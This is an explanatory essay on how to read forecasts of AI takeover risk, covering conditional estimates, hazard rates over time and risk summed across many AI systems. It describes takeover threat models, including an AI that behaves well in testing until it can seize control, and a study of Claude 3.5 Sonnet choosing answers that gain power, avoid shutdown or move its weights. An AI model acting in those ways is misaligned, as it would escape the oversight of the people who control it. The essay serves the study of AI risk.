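The fifth row is roughly the chance of takeover, and the sixth converts that into the chance of existential catastrophe. Carlsmith rounded the result to 5%. He regarded it as a lower bound and said he would add a percentage point or two, because AI could also take power in ways that don't fit every step.

The 5% estimate allows for a 35% chance that nobody can build such systems by 2070. A reader who is certain that such systems will be possible by then can drop the first row, which gives 0.051 / 0.65 ≈ 7.9%. Carlsmith noted that assuming that advanced systems exist, or choosing a later date, would raise the figure.

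In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%. The note doesn't give new numbers for the steps. Within the chain, faster AI progress can't explain the whole increase, because even a 100% probability for the first step would raise the product only to 7.9%. He must also have become more worried about a later step or about routes outside the chain. When he left Open Philanthropy for Anthropic in November 2025, he wrote that he was substantially more worried about existential risk from misaligned AI than the typical person there.

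Small changes to the estimates for each step can change the total a lot. Carlsmith's own low and high guesses for each step gave totals from about 1% to about 40%. Rohin Shah, who reviewed the report in the Alignment Newsletter, estimated the steps himself before looking at Carlsmith's numbers and got 3%. He raised this to about 4% after deciding that his estimate for the fourth step was too low.

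Critics objected more to the method. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has warned about superintelligence for two decades, agreed that the risk by 2070 was at least 5% but called that number much too low. He thought it more natural to list the many things that could each cause disaster than to list things that must all go wrong. In *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Lifland made a related complaint that the chain is built around how we might fail to avoid a catastrophe, when it could be built around how we might reach a state in which one is extremely unlikely. If reaching safety took five achievements, each 80% likely given the ones before, the chance of safety would be 0.8⁵ ≈ 33%. People hesitate to give any single step a probability near 100%, so a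 long list of required steps makes the outcome look unlikely, whether that outcome is disaster or safety.

Carlsmith knew of this danger and tried a version with three steps and another in positive terms, and got about the same answer. But in the positive version, any one good outcome is enough to avoid disaster, so that version doesn't test Lifland's worry. Carlsmith also admitted that he had grown used to thinking in his six steps.

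He also warned that people find it hard to imagine that an earlier step has happened and adjust their estimates for the later ones. Suppose a forecaster thinks alignment is equally likely to be hard or easy, and that each of two steps towards disaster has a 90% chance if it is hard and a 10% chance if it is easy. Each step is then 50% likely by itself. But if the first step happens, alignment is probably hard, so the second becomes 82% likely, and the chance of both is 0.5 × 0.82 = 41%. Multiplying the two 50% figures would give only 25%.

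In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates raises a different concern, that averages mislead when someone's uncertainty about the conditional probabilities spans several orders of magnitude. He calculated a best estimate of about 1.6% and thought it more likely than not that the risk of catastrophe was under 3%. The spread is useful to know, but anyone who has to give one probability still has to average. For someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 50%, the law of total probability gives 25.5%.

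How a forecaster combines the steps can affect the total more than the probability of any single step. The forum post *My P(doom) is 17.42%* uses a chain of eleven claims. It raises several of their probabilities after a year of AI progress, but most of the increase in the total comes from dropping a correction that had cut the earlier estimate more than tenfold.

### "If anyone builds it"

Some of the most alarming claims about AI are conditional. Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI, put the condition in the title of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *The Problem* (2024), MIRI's researchers expect an unprecedented catastrophe if smarter-than-human AI arrives this decade. In a 2025 version with the same title, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, including Soares and Yudkowsky, expect human extinction if researchers build superintelligence "with anything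 like the field's current technical understanding or methods".

That sentence applies only if somebody builds superintelligence, and does so without understanding it much better than people do today. The authors also argue that a sufficiently aggressive policy response could avert the catastrophe. A reader could accept 95% as the risk under those conditions but think there is a 60% chance that governments prevent them. If the risk is otherwise negligible, that reader's total would be 0.4 × 0.95 = 38%. Someone more hopeful about governments would get a lower total without disputing anything about the technology.

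*P(doom|AGI) is high* puts doom at about 90% given AGI, but in the comments its author is "reasonably optimistic that we can just stop building AGI". One commenter suggested that early, weaker AGI might alarm people enough to change course. The author replied that this had no bearing on a probability that takes AGI as given. That is right about a ban before AGI is built, because the ban lowers P(AGI). But if the first AGI alarms people and they shut it down or contain it, they lower P(takeover | AGI), and a conditional estimate should allow for that.

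Geoffrey Irving's figure is harder to classify. He was chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute and had earlier worked at OpenAI and DeepMind. *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (Irving, 2026) gives about a 50% chance that "we all die because of the development of smarter-than-human AI". The sentence has no "if", so it reads as a total probability. But in a post on X on 15 October, Irving made the figure conditional on someone creating superintelligence. By then, the headline on *OpenAI safety leader quits amid further expert warning* (Milmo, 2026) had given a "50% chance we all die" because of AI, without that condition.

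One person could hold both Irving's view and Hubinger's, even though Irving's 50% looks far more pessimistic than Hubinger's figure of more than 10% within the next decade. If she thinks there is a 20% chance that someone creates superintelligence within the decade, and a 50% chance that it then kills everyone before the decade ends, her total for the decade is 0.2 × 0.5 = 10%. Any higher chance of superintelligence would put her total above 10%.

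Irving assumed that superintelligence would be built, but not that people would do nothing to prevent harm. He wrote that human actions are part of what determines the odds, that the next two to ten years will decide the outcome, and that the time to pause AI development is now.

### What would "no effort" mean?

Christiano has put numbers on how much the human response matters. In 2023 he published probabilities for several outcomes, among them a 22% chance of AI takeover, and readers asked in the comments how much prevention he was assuming. He first suggested a 50% chance of takeover with no policy effort to avoid it, against 22% with realistic efforts. Then he noticed that the two figures covered different things. The 22% included 7 percentage points for takeovers by later AI that other AI systems build. For takeover by systems that humans build, his figures were:

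| Assumption about prevention | Chance of takeover |
|---|---|
| Realistic efforts | about 15% |
| No effort | about 50% |
| No effort, continuing indefinitely | perhaps 80–90%, if nothing else goes wrong first |

The last row is less precise than the others because it covers takeover happening eventually. By these figures, realistic efforts lower the risk from 50% to 15%, a 70% reduction.

But Christiano doubted that "no effort" was a "fully coherent counterfactual". Companies want products that work, so they will try to fix an AI that deceives its customers even if none of them has thought about takeover. Armies and police forces will buy AI to win wars and enforce existing laws, including against other AI. Christiano kept all of this and excluded only new laws aimed at AI, but he noted that it is hard to separate voluntary measures from regulation. Excluding ordinary precautions as well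 would mean imagining companies that don't mind when their products cheat them. The risk in such a world might be very high, but it would tell us little about the risk in ours.

One commenter put the risk without an effective response at 95% or more, and explained that this meant a response too weak for the danger, however hard people had tried. That condition makes a high figure almost automatic, because a response that fails to prevent takeover is by definition too weak. Most of the disagreement is then about the chance that the response is strong enough.

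A scenario is easier to assess when it specifies what people do and don't do. Ajeya Cotra, then a colleague of Carlsmith's, argued in a 2022 report that the easiest route to transformative AI probably leads to takeover "without specific countermeasures". In an interview with Future Matters, she described an imaginary company that is racing its competitors and makes what she called a naive safety effort. It tests its AI for embarrassing or destructive behaviour and trains that behaviour away, much as companies did at the time. But it makes little effort to check whether the AI is behaving well in order to gain power later. Cotra therefore assumes that the company does ordinary safety work but doesn't take particular measures, such as examining the AI's internal workings for signs of deception when it misbehaves.

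Human responses enter Carlsmith's total at the fourth and fifth steps of his chain. He gave the fourth step a 35% chance of not happening, partly because he expected "warning shots", smaller failures that alarm people, and thought companies would have strong reasons to avoid trillion-dollar mistakes. In the fifth step he allowed for the world responding effectively after such a disaster. To estimate the risk with little human response, someone might raise both steps to 90%. The product would then be 0.65 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.95 ≈ 16%, about three times his total, with no change in how soon the technology arrives or how hard it is to make safe.

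### When a warning changes the risk

A forecast of AI takeover can change the likelihood of takeover, unlike a forecast of rain, which doesn't affect the weather. If people hear that the risk is high and act on it, the risk may fall.

Some people are already acting. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Gowers (2026) reports that Jacob Tsimerman announced, right after receiving a Fields Medal, that he was leaving mathematical research for AI safety, partly because of the danger that AI could kill everyone. In September Tsimerman announced a Mathematical AI Safety Institute, and Gowers joined its advisory panel. Gowers had avoided reading about the subject for fear of what it might oblige him to do. He asked whether, if he came to believe in a 30% chance of extinction within five years, he could look his young grandson in the face without making a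 big effort to reduce it.

None of this shows that the risk has fallen. Tsimerman thinks an international treaty to slow AI down would probably do far more than mathematicians can. But a forecaster who gives a total has to guess how people will react, including to forecasts like hers. Suppose the risk would be 30% without any warnings, and each percentage point experts announce prompts enough action to lower the risk by half a point. If they announce 30%, the risk falls to 15%, so their figure is too high. If they announce 15%, people do less and the risk is 22.5%, so their figure is too low. Only 20% stays correct once announced, because 30 − 20/2 = 20.

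The effect of a real warning is much less predictable, and a warning could even raise the risk, because a government that hears superintelligence is close might decide to build it first. But the example shows why someone who wants to prompt action may prefer "30% if we carry on like this" to "20% overall".

Real incidents can also serve as warnings. The survey report *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asked about AI catastrophes that kill more than a tenth of humanity. Some forecasters expected earlier warning events to lead to protective rules before the death toll could get that high. As precedents, Carlsmith notes that nuclear accidents led countries such as the US to build fewer reactors, and that people have largely chosen not to clone humans. He adds that this could fail with AI if capabilities grow too fast for anyone to learn from early failures, or if a system behaves well for years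 after release because it isn't yet strong enough to win.

This makes it hard to judge a warning afterwards. If no disaster has happened by September 2036, that will be weak evidence against Hubinger's figure, since a 10% risk leaves a 90% chance of survival. If governments have restricted AI by then, survival will be even weaker evidence of how high the risk would have been without the restrictions.

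## Over what period does the risk run?

Hubinger's ten years end in September 2036, but other people give the risk of AI takeover for the next year, this century or all time, so the same percentage can mean very different risks. If the danger stays constant, a 10% risk over ten years is about 1% a year, whereas a risk of 10% every year adds up to about 65% over the same period.

### From a yearly risk to a total

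The easiest way to convert an annual probability into one for a longer period is to work out the chance of getting through the whole period without a takeover. Suppose the chance of a takeover is 10% in each year that humanity reaches without one. The chance of getting through one year is then 0.9, through two years 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and through ten years 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35. That leaves a 65% chance of a takeover within ten years. Adding 10% ten times would give 100%, which is too high because the second year's 10% applies only to the 90% of futures with no takeover in the first.

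The general version uses a hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that an event happens, given that it hasn't happened yet. The rate can change from one moment to the next. Call it h(t) at time t, and let S(t) be the chance that no takeover has happened by then. Over a very short time dt, a fraction h(t)dt of the remaining safe futures ends in takeover, so

S(t + dt) = S(t) × (1 − h(t)dt).

When x is tiny, 1 − x is almost the same as e^(−x), where e is about 2.718. S(t) is the product of many such factors, and multiplying powers of e means adding their exponents. If H is the hazard summed over the whole period (strictly, its integral), the chance of getting through is e^(−H), and the cumulative risk is

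P(takeover during the period) = 1 − e^(−H).

A 10% risk over one year corresponds to a hazard of about 0.105 a year. Ten such years give H = 1.05, and 1 − e^(−1.05) is the same 65% as before. With a constant hazard, the three readings of "10%" compare as follows:

| Stated risk | Over a year | Over a decade | Over a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% a year | 10% | 65% | 99.997% |
| 10% a decade | 1.0% | 10% | 65% |
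| 10% a century | 0.1% | 1.0% | 10% |

### When the conversion fails

The table doesn't help if the hazard changes over time, as it probably does for AI. At a constant hazard, a 10% risk by September 2036 would mean about 4.4% by the end of 2030. But Hubinger was worried about superintelligence, not present models. Nearly all of his 10% falls after 2030 if he expects superintelligence in 2033, but by the end of 2030 if he expects it in 2028 and thinks the outcome will be clear within a year or two.

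The conversion also fails when a forecaster is unsure of the annual risk. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that the world is dangerous, with a 20% risk of takeover every year, and a 50% chance that it is completely safe. Her risk for the first year is 0.5 × 0.2 = 10%. Compounding 10% a year would give about 65% over ten years, but her actual ten-year risk is 0.5 × (1 − 0.8¹⁰) ≈ 45%. It can never exceed 50% over any period.

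Her yearly risk also falls as time passes, even if nothing about AI changes. Ten years without a takeover would be much more likely in the safe world than in the dangerous one, so after ten such years she should put the chance that she lives in the dangerous world at only about 10%, and the risk for the following year at about 2%. Many people who give a figure for takeover are unsure in the same way, because they don't know whether alignment is hard. We can't simply compound their one-year figure as we would the chance of rolling a six.

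### State risks and transition risks

Freitas-Groff's distinction between state risks and transition risks goes back to Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). A state risk grows with the time spent in danger, as when someone sleeps under an unstable cliff. A transition risk, which Bostrom called a step risk, doesn't necessarily grow with that time. His example was crossing a minefield, where running twice as fast doesn't halve the danger.

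H grows for as long as the situation lasts if the state risk is constant, but it has a limit if the risk comes from a transition. In the second case, the uncertainty is partly about when the transition happens.

A constant yearly risk and a one-time risk can look almost identical over short periods. Suppose Farah thinks AI poses a 1% risk of takeover every year, while Goran thinks the danger comes only at the moment AGI arrives. He gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving in any year if it hasn't already, and a 20% chance of taking over immediately if it does. His estimate for the first year is 0.05 × 0.2 = 1%, the same as Farah's. Over ten years, hers is 9.6% and his is 8.0%. Over a century, hers is 63% but his is just under 20%, because he thinks AGI will almost certainly have arrived by then, and he sees no risk after its arrival.

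Whether AI takeover is more like a transition risk or a state risk depends on what happens after the first superintelligence. If it does what people want and helps them stop anyone from building a dangerous one, most of the risk may be over. If many companies keep building new systems and altering old ones, each new generation could bring another transition risk, and over a long series these add up much like a state risk. Slowing down doesn't reduce a transition risk by itself, but people can use the time to prepare.

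### A clock that starts today or with AGI

"Within ten years" can mean ten years from now or ten years from the arrival of AGI. Hubinger counted from the day he posted, while Freitas-Groff mostly counted from the arrival of superhuman AI, whenever that comes.

Converting one kind of figure into the other takes a forecast of when AGI will arrive. If F(s) is the chance of takeover within s years of AGI's arrival, then

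P(takeover by year T) = the sum, over every year t up to T, of P(AGI arrives in year t) × F(T − t).

Suppose a forecaster thinks AGI has a 30% chance of arriving two years from now, a 30% chance of arriving eight years from now, and a 40% chance of taking more than ten years. She puts the risk of takeover at 10% within two years of its arrival and 20% within eight years. Her risk for the next ten years is

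0.3 × 0.20 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0 = 9%.

If she then became convinced that AGI was at least fifteen years away, the 9% would fall to zero, but her 20% for the eight years after AGI would stay the same unless she thought people would use the delay to make AI safer. A reader who saw only the first figure would think she had stopped worrying about AI.

### Sceptics and worriers over a thousand years

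People who disagree sharply about the risk from AI this century can come close to agreeing about the risk over the next ten centuries. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an adversarial collaboration, a project in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it in April and May 2023 with 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics. The concerned group were all experts in relevant fields, and nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests. The institute had seen the same split between experts and superforecasters in a larger tournament the year before.

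The participants spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Over the eight weeks, the concerned group's median answer fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Many participants who changed their forecasts said the arguments weren't the reason. Of the six concerned participants who lowered theirs, three cited the attention AI had started to get from policymakers and the public after GPT-4's release.

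The question defined catastrophe strictly, as human extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse" that began before 2100. A collapse counted if, for at least a million years, either the world economy produced less than $1 trillion a year in 2022 dollars or the population stayed below one million. A takeover that left ten million people alive in a booming economy would therefore not count. One commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* largely shared the concerned group's views but thought extinction perhaps five times less likely than extremely bad outcomes from AI, and found the focus on extinction confusing.

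The institute also asked about a wider list of bad outcomes and three successive periods. The list covered:

- extinction because people misuse AI, because an AI intends it, or because an AI causes it unintentionally;
- a fall in the population to less than half its 2023 level, through misuse or misalignment;
- average human well-being below 4 out of 10, through misuse, misalignment or accidents.

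The first two columns of figures below show each group's median forecast of the probability that at least one of these would happen in each period. The other two convert those medians into a rough yearly risk, treating each group's medians as if they were one person's beliefs.

| Period | Concerned | Sceptics | Concerned, per year | Sceptics, per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% | 0.56% | 0.10% |
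| 2100–2200 | 3% | 12% | 0.05% | 0.14% |
| 2200–3023 | 1% | 20% | 0.002% | 0.03% |

Over the whole thousand years, the median chance that none of these things happens was 60% among the concerned and 70% among the sceptics. Subtracting these from 100% gives the institute's totals of 40% and 30%. The sceptics' medians for the three periods add up to nearly 40%, rather than 30%, because the median forecast for each question can come from a different person.

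The sceptics expect more danger after 2100 than the concerned group does. The concerned group's forecast looks like a transition risk, with nearly all the danger in the first 77 years and very little for anyone who survives them. The yearly risk in the sceptics' forecast rises slightly in the 22nd century and is still noticeable after that.

The near-agreement at 40% and 30% comes partly from the longer period and partly from the wider list. On the strict question, the concerned group's figure was about 170 times the sceptics'. On the wider list, it was less than five times the sceptics' with the same 2100 deadline, and only a third higher than theirs with the deadline extended to 3023. In percentage points, though, the wider list increased the gap from 20 to 27, and the longer period then narrowed it to 10. The totals also aren't estimates of takeover. The median sceptic gave a 4% chance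 that people misusing AI would cause a large fall in well-being by 2100, which could happen with humans still fully in control.

Both groups expected AI to outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant thinking tasks by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned. They disagreed about what would come next. The institute asked when AI would replace humans as the main force determining the future, with at least as much power over humans as humans had over other species in 2023. The concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. Three of the eleven sceptics answered "never". Some participants didn't think AI replacing humans in this way would necessarily be bad.

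The sceptics expected that many important tasks would still need people, as has happened with self-driving cars, and that robots would improve more slowly than software. They gave about a 20% chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 but not be widely used, while the concerned group gave 4%. One sceptic said his view of the risk would be "substantially different" for the 22nd, 23rd or 24th century.

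The institute picked only 22 participants, and picked them because they disagreed, so the medians are weak evidence of what experts or forecasters in general believe. Nobody can be expected to predict the year 3000 well either, as many participants acknowledged. But Rosenberg and colleagues do show that someone who puts the risk of catastrophe by 2100 at 0.12% may still expect AI to go badly wrong later.

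They also found that events in the next few years were unlikely to settle the disagreement. The best question they found for narrowing the gap between the groups' views was whether testers would conclude by 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to close only about 5% of that gap.

### What AI forecasters expect

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), which Harford called the Automatic AI Risks Outlook. It takes the median of forecasts from four leading AI models. Each model searches the web, then gives a probability with a short explanation (Forecasting Research Institute, *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)*, 2026).

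The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives four models' forecasts of a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's population and has AI as its immediate cause. On 10 September 2026, two days after Hubinger's post, the median forecasts were 0.01% within 12 months, 0.47% by the end of 2030, 6% by the end of 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. The four models' forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. Harford, writing soon afterwards, put the 2050 figure below 5%. The difference is probably because the institute updates the forecasts every week.

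The panel of human experts in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gave lower figures on a similar question in May and June, putting the risk at 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100.

The yearly risk implied by the models' forecasts changes over time. It is 0.01% for the first year, about 0.14% from then until the end of 2030, about 0.29% from 2031 to 2050 and about 0.14% for the rest of the century. Keeping the first year's figure constant would give a total risk of about 0.7% by 2100, but the models' forecast is 12.3%.

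The forecasts also depend on how quickly AI improves. The institute asked the models to assume that the best AI six months later would score higher on a standard index of capabilities than they had forecast. Their estimate of the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42, which would take 0.47% to about 0.67%.

It is unclear how far to trust these forecasts. AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions that are answered within months. But Alexander (2026) points out in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that researchers still need to learn how their performance declines on less traditional questions, and whether a catastrophe will happen by 2050 is among the least traditional. The headline figures are also not probabilities of takeover. A takeover that killed few people wouldn't count, and the institute asks the models separately about humans losing power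 to AI.

### Does control have to hold forever?

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, puts the risk from superintelligence above 99%, partly because people would have to keep a superintelligence under control for as long as it exists. During that time it would keep learning and changing, people would keep trying to misuse it, and a single failure could be irreversible. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, Yampolskiy compared the task to building a "perpetual safety machine", which he thinks is as impossible as a perpetual motion machine.

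The mathematics supports him if the yearly risk never falls below some fixed level. However small that level is, the cumulative hazard H grows without limit, so the probability of no takeover, e^(−H), approaches zero. Even a hazard of 0.1% a year gives a 63% risk over a thousand years and more than 99% over five thousand.

But if the hazard falls fast enough, H stays finite and the risk stays below 100%. Suppose the risk is 10% in the first decade and the hazard halves every decade after that. The total hazard for all time is twice the first decade's, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2. The chance of never having a takeover is therefore 0.9² = 81%, so the risk for all time is 19%.

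A takeover can be certain eventually even if the hazard keeps falling. If the hazard is half the first decade's level in the second decade, a third of it in the third, a quarter in the fourth and so on, the sum grows without limit, so a takeover will happen eventually, though it could take a very long time. If the risk in the first decade is 10%, the total risk would be about 42% after a thousand years and 72% after a million.

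Yampolskiy's conclusion therefore depends on what happens to the hazard after people build superintelligence. It might fall quickly if the first systems are on humanity's side, since they could improve their own safety and watch for dangerous rivals. It might stay high if each generation is harder to understand than the last, or if more and more people can build one. We can't infer which will happen from the fact that control has to last forever, so his conclusion must rest mainly on his other arguments that superintelligence is uncontrollable in principle.

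The argument from time would also apply to nuclear war, engineered diseases and anything else with a yearly risk that never goes away, but they can't all be what destroys humanity. If AI carried a constant risk of 0.1% a year and all other causes combined carried the same risk, there would be only a 50% chance that AI was the cause.

Even where the argument succeeds, it doesn't establish when takeover would happen. With a constant hazard of 0.01% a year, takeover is certain in the long run, but the cumulative risk would take almost 7,000 years to reach 50%. Someone who says "99%" for this reason may be less worried about the next decade than Hubinger is.

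### Christiano's figures for one year and three

Christiano has recently given figures for much shorter periods. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported that in September 2026 Christiano wrote of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". He was more specific in November, first in a public lecture series in Toronto and then on a podcast.

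Christiano opened the first lecture, on 9 November, with what he called his most important sentence, that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes this and the definition of takeover that followed, in which anyone who wanted to stop the AI systems would be as powerless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. Christiano thought it reasonably likely that many people would die, but his definition didn't require it.

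According to Wells, Christiano said it was hard to put a number on "high". He said a takeover in the next three years is "something like a coin flip" if AI development continues as rapidly as possible. He hoped the real risk was lower because governments might slow development, but he thought it would still be "exceptionally high". He saw a meaningful risk in the next six to twelve months, which Field (2026) also reports in *'Sock puppets'*, but said that much of the risk lay further out.

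In the interview *Paul Christiano*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) asked Christiano about the risk of takeover in the next six to twelve months. Christiano said it was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk over the next year". If developers took no precautions that would slow them down much, he said, it would be "significantly more than a 10% risk". He also saw "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year if development did not slow.

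"More like 10% than 1%" gives only an order of magnitude. Someone whose estimate was 5% or 15% could honestly say it. Most retellings made it more exact. Constantin (2026) quoted it in full, but under the headline *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) says that Christiano "assigned" a 10% chance. It also makes the 50% conditional on AI labs failing to take "proactive steps". This differs from the condition Wells reports, since labs could take many such steps while still developing AI as fast as possible. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, kept the condition about speed but left out the three years.

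If 10% after one year and 50% after three were points on the same curve, the chance of getting through the second and third years would be 0.5 / 0.9 ≈ 56%, or a risk of about 25% in each year. Christiano would then seem to expect the yearly risk to more than double after November 2027.

But the two points belong to different curves. The 10% includes cases where something slows development down, because he put the risk higher if nothing does. The 50% applies if development goes as fast as possible. A curve for full speed would have to start from "significantly more than 10%", and he gave no number for that.

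His figure for superintelligence does suggest an upper limit. If only a superintelligence could take over, and there is a one in three chance of having one within a year at full speed, the first year's risk at full speed can't exceed about 33%. So it lies somewhere between 10% and 33%, and the shape of the curve depends on where:

| Takeover risk in the first year at full speed | Risk in each of the next two years, for a total of 50% |
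|---|---|
| 10% | 25% |
| 21% | 21% |
| 33% | 13% |

The yearly risk could be rising, flat or falling, depending on a number he didn't give. We can't tell which from his remark that much of the risk is further out, because in every row more than a third of the three-year risk falls after the first year.

There is even less information for drawing a curve that allows for a slowdown. It would start at roughly 10% and reach "high" by November 2029, presumably still below 50%. A constant 10% a year would give 27% by then, but Christiano didn't say the yearly risk would stay constant, and governments could slow development in the second year as easily as in the first.

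Extending either curve to ten years, to compare it with Hubinger's figure, would be even worse. A 50% risk every three years compounds to about 90% over a decade. But if superintelligence arrived in 2028 and humans were still in control in 2030, most of the danger might have passed, and Christiano's figures don't cover the years after that.

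## Is it the risk from one AI system or from all of them together?

A small risk from each of many AI systems can add up to a large one, much as a small yearly risk does over a century. But AI systems can share a design and go wrong together, or one system might stop another. The total risk therefore depends on how many systems there are, how they are related, and what the speaker counts as one system.

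### What counts as one system

Training produces a model, a huge set of numbers that determines how an AI responds to whatever people give it. The company can then run thousands of copies of that model at once, and each copy can take many actions an hour. Someone who talks about a 1% risk of takeover "from an AI system" could mean any of these:

| Unit | What a 1% risk per unit would imply |
|---|---|
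| One action, such as a reply or a command on a computer | Humans would probably lose control within minutes, since people use AI billions of times a day |
| One running copy | Takeover would be almost certain, unless the copies succeed or fail together |
| One trained model | The total could be large, since companies release many models |
| One training run | Much the same, but counting models that nobody releases |
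| One developer | The 1% covers everything that company ever builds |
| All AI ever built | The total is 1% |

Models and training runs don't match one to one. A company may turn the result of one run into several products, or abandon it. A takeover attempt could also begin before a run has finished.

Suppose five companies each release four models a year for ten years, making 200 models with equal and independent risks. If Hubinger's 10% were the total risk, each model would carry a risk of about 0.05%. If 10% were the risk from each model, the chance of getting through all 200 without a takeover would be less than one in a billion.

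### The formula for independent units

Let p be the chance that one unit causes a takeover, and suppose that what happens with one unit has no bearing on the others. As with a constant yearly risk over n years, we multiply the n chances of no takeover together, so

P(at least one causes a takeover) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Risk per unit | 10 units | 100 units | 1,000 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | 99.996% |
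| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

When n × p is small, the total risk is close to n × p. When n × p reaches 1, the total risk is about 63%, however small p is. If an action has a one in a billion chance of causing a disaster and AI systems take it a billion times, the chance of at least one disaster is about 63%.

### Forecasting rare behaviours

The assumption of independence works best for single replies. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked at Anthropic, used it in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* to forecast what a language model would do in wide use from a much smaller test. A typical safety test has hundreds or thousands of queries, while users send billions a day, so a test can easily miss a rare but dangerous reply.

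A test may produce no dangerous replies to count, so Jones and colleagues estimated how likely each query was to draw one if the model answered it repeatedly. A model that refuses to explain how to make chlorine gas might still explain it once in ten thousand tries, and some wordings of the request are more likely to get the explanation than others.

When an AI system is widely used, much of the risk comes from the few most dangerous queries, which a small test probably doesn't contain. To estimate how dangerous these would be, the researchers used extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, such as the worst flood in a century. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values follow one of three distributions, whatever the rest of the data look like. The researchers assumed one of these, the Gumbel distribution.

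Here p is the chance that a query gets a dangerous reply, and the query's score is −log(−log p), which rises with p. For each of the ten highest scores in the test, they calculated the share of queries that scored at least as high. Under the Gumbel assumption, the logarithm of that share falls linearly as the score rises. They fitted a line to the ten points and extended it to shares too small for the test to measure, such as one query in 100,000.

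For example, suppose the most dangerous query in a typical hundred has a one in a million (10⁻⁶) chance of working, and the most dangerous in a typical thousand has a one in ten thousand (10⁻⁴) chance. The exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4. If the line is straight, it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in queries, to 2.67 for ten thousand and 1.78 for a hundred thousand. The most dangerous query in a hundred thousand would then work about 1.7% of the time, although no query in the test came close to that.

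To forecast the chance of at least one dangerous reply, the team used the formula with a different p for each query:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

They found that this chance could be high even when no single query was likely to work.

The researchers tested the method on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the versions of both from before their final training. Another AI wrote 100,000 requests for information about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When the researchers used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. In a wider set of tests on the most dangerous query, 72% were that close, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. A forecast that is too low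 could lead a developer to release something dangerous.

Jones and colleagues also tested behaviour closer to takeover. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet many standing instructions, such as to act as a health assistant, and then asked it questions with two possible answers, one of which would increase the AI's power, keep it from going offline, or move its weights (the numbers that make up the model) or other important information elsewhere. They forecast the highest probability that the model would choose that answer under any of the instructions, and were off by 5 percentage points on average. The error rose to 14 points for questions where no instructions in the small test had made that answer more likely than not.

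These are good results for a hard problem, but they don't give a probability of takeover. The largest forecasts covered at most a thousand times as many queries as the test, but a developer may need to forecast from thousands of queries to billions. The forecasts also relied on the assumption that users would send the same kinds of query as the testers. An AI that behaves well until it has a real chance of taking control would break that assumption, because the situation where it is most dangerous wouldn't resemble anything in the test. Finally, one reply can contain a complete recipe for chlorine gas, whereas a takeover would need many actions to succeed against people trying to stop them.

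### Systems that share a flaw

It is much less plausible that the risks from whole models are independent. Suppose that 100 units each have a 1% risk, but they are so alike that either all would take over or none would. The total risk is then 1%, the same as for one unit.

In a case between these extremes, there is a 10% chance that a training method everyone uses has a serious flaw. If it does, each unit independently has a 10% chance of causing a takeover. If it doesn't, none of them will. The risk from one unit is still 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. For 100 units, the total is

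0.1 × (1 − 0.9¹⁰⁰) ≈ 10%,

because a takeover is almost certain if the method is flawed and impossible otherwise.

| How the units are related | 1 unit | 10 units | 100 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1% | 9.6% | 63% |
| Possible shared flaw | 1% | 6.5% | 10% |
| One fate for all | 1% | 1% | 1% |

However the risks from individual systems are related, the total risk can't be lower than the largest of them or higher than their sum. If each of 100 systems carries a 1% risk, the total could be anywhere from 1% to 100%.

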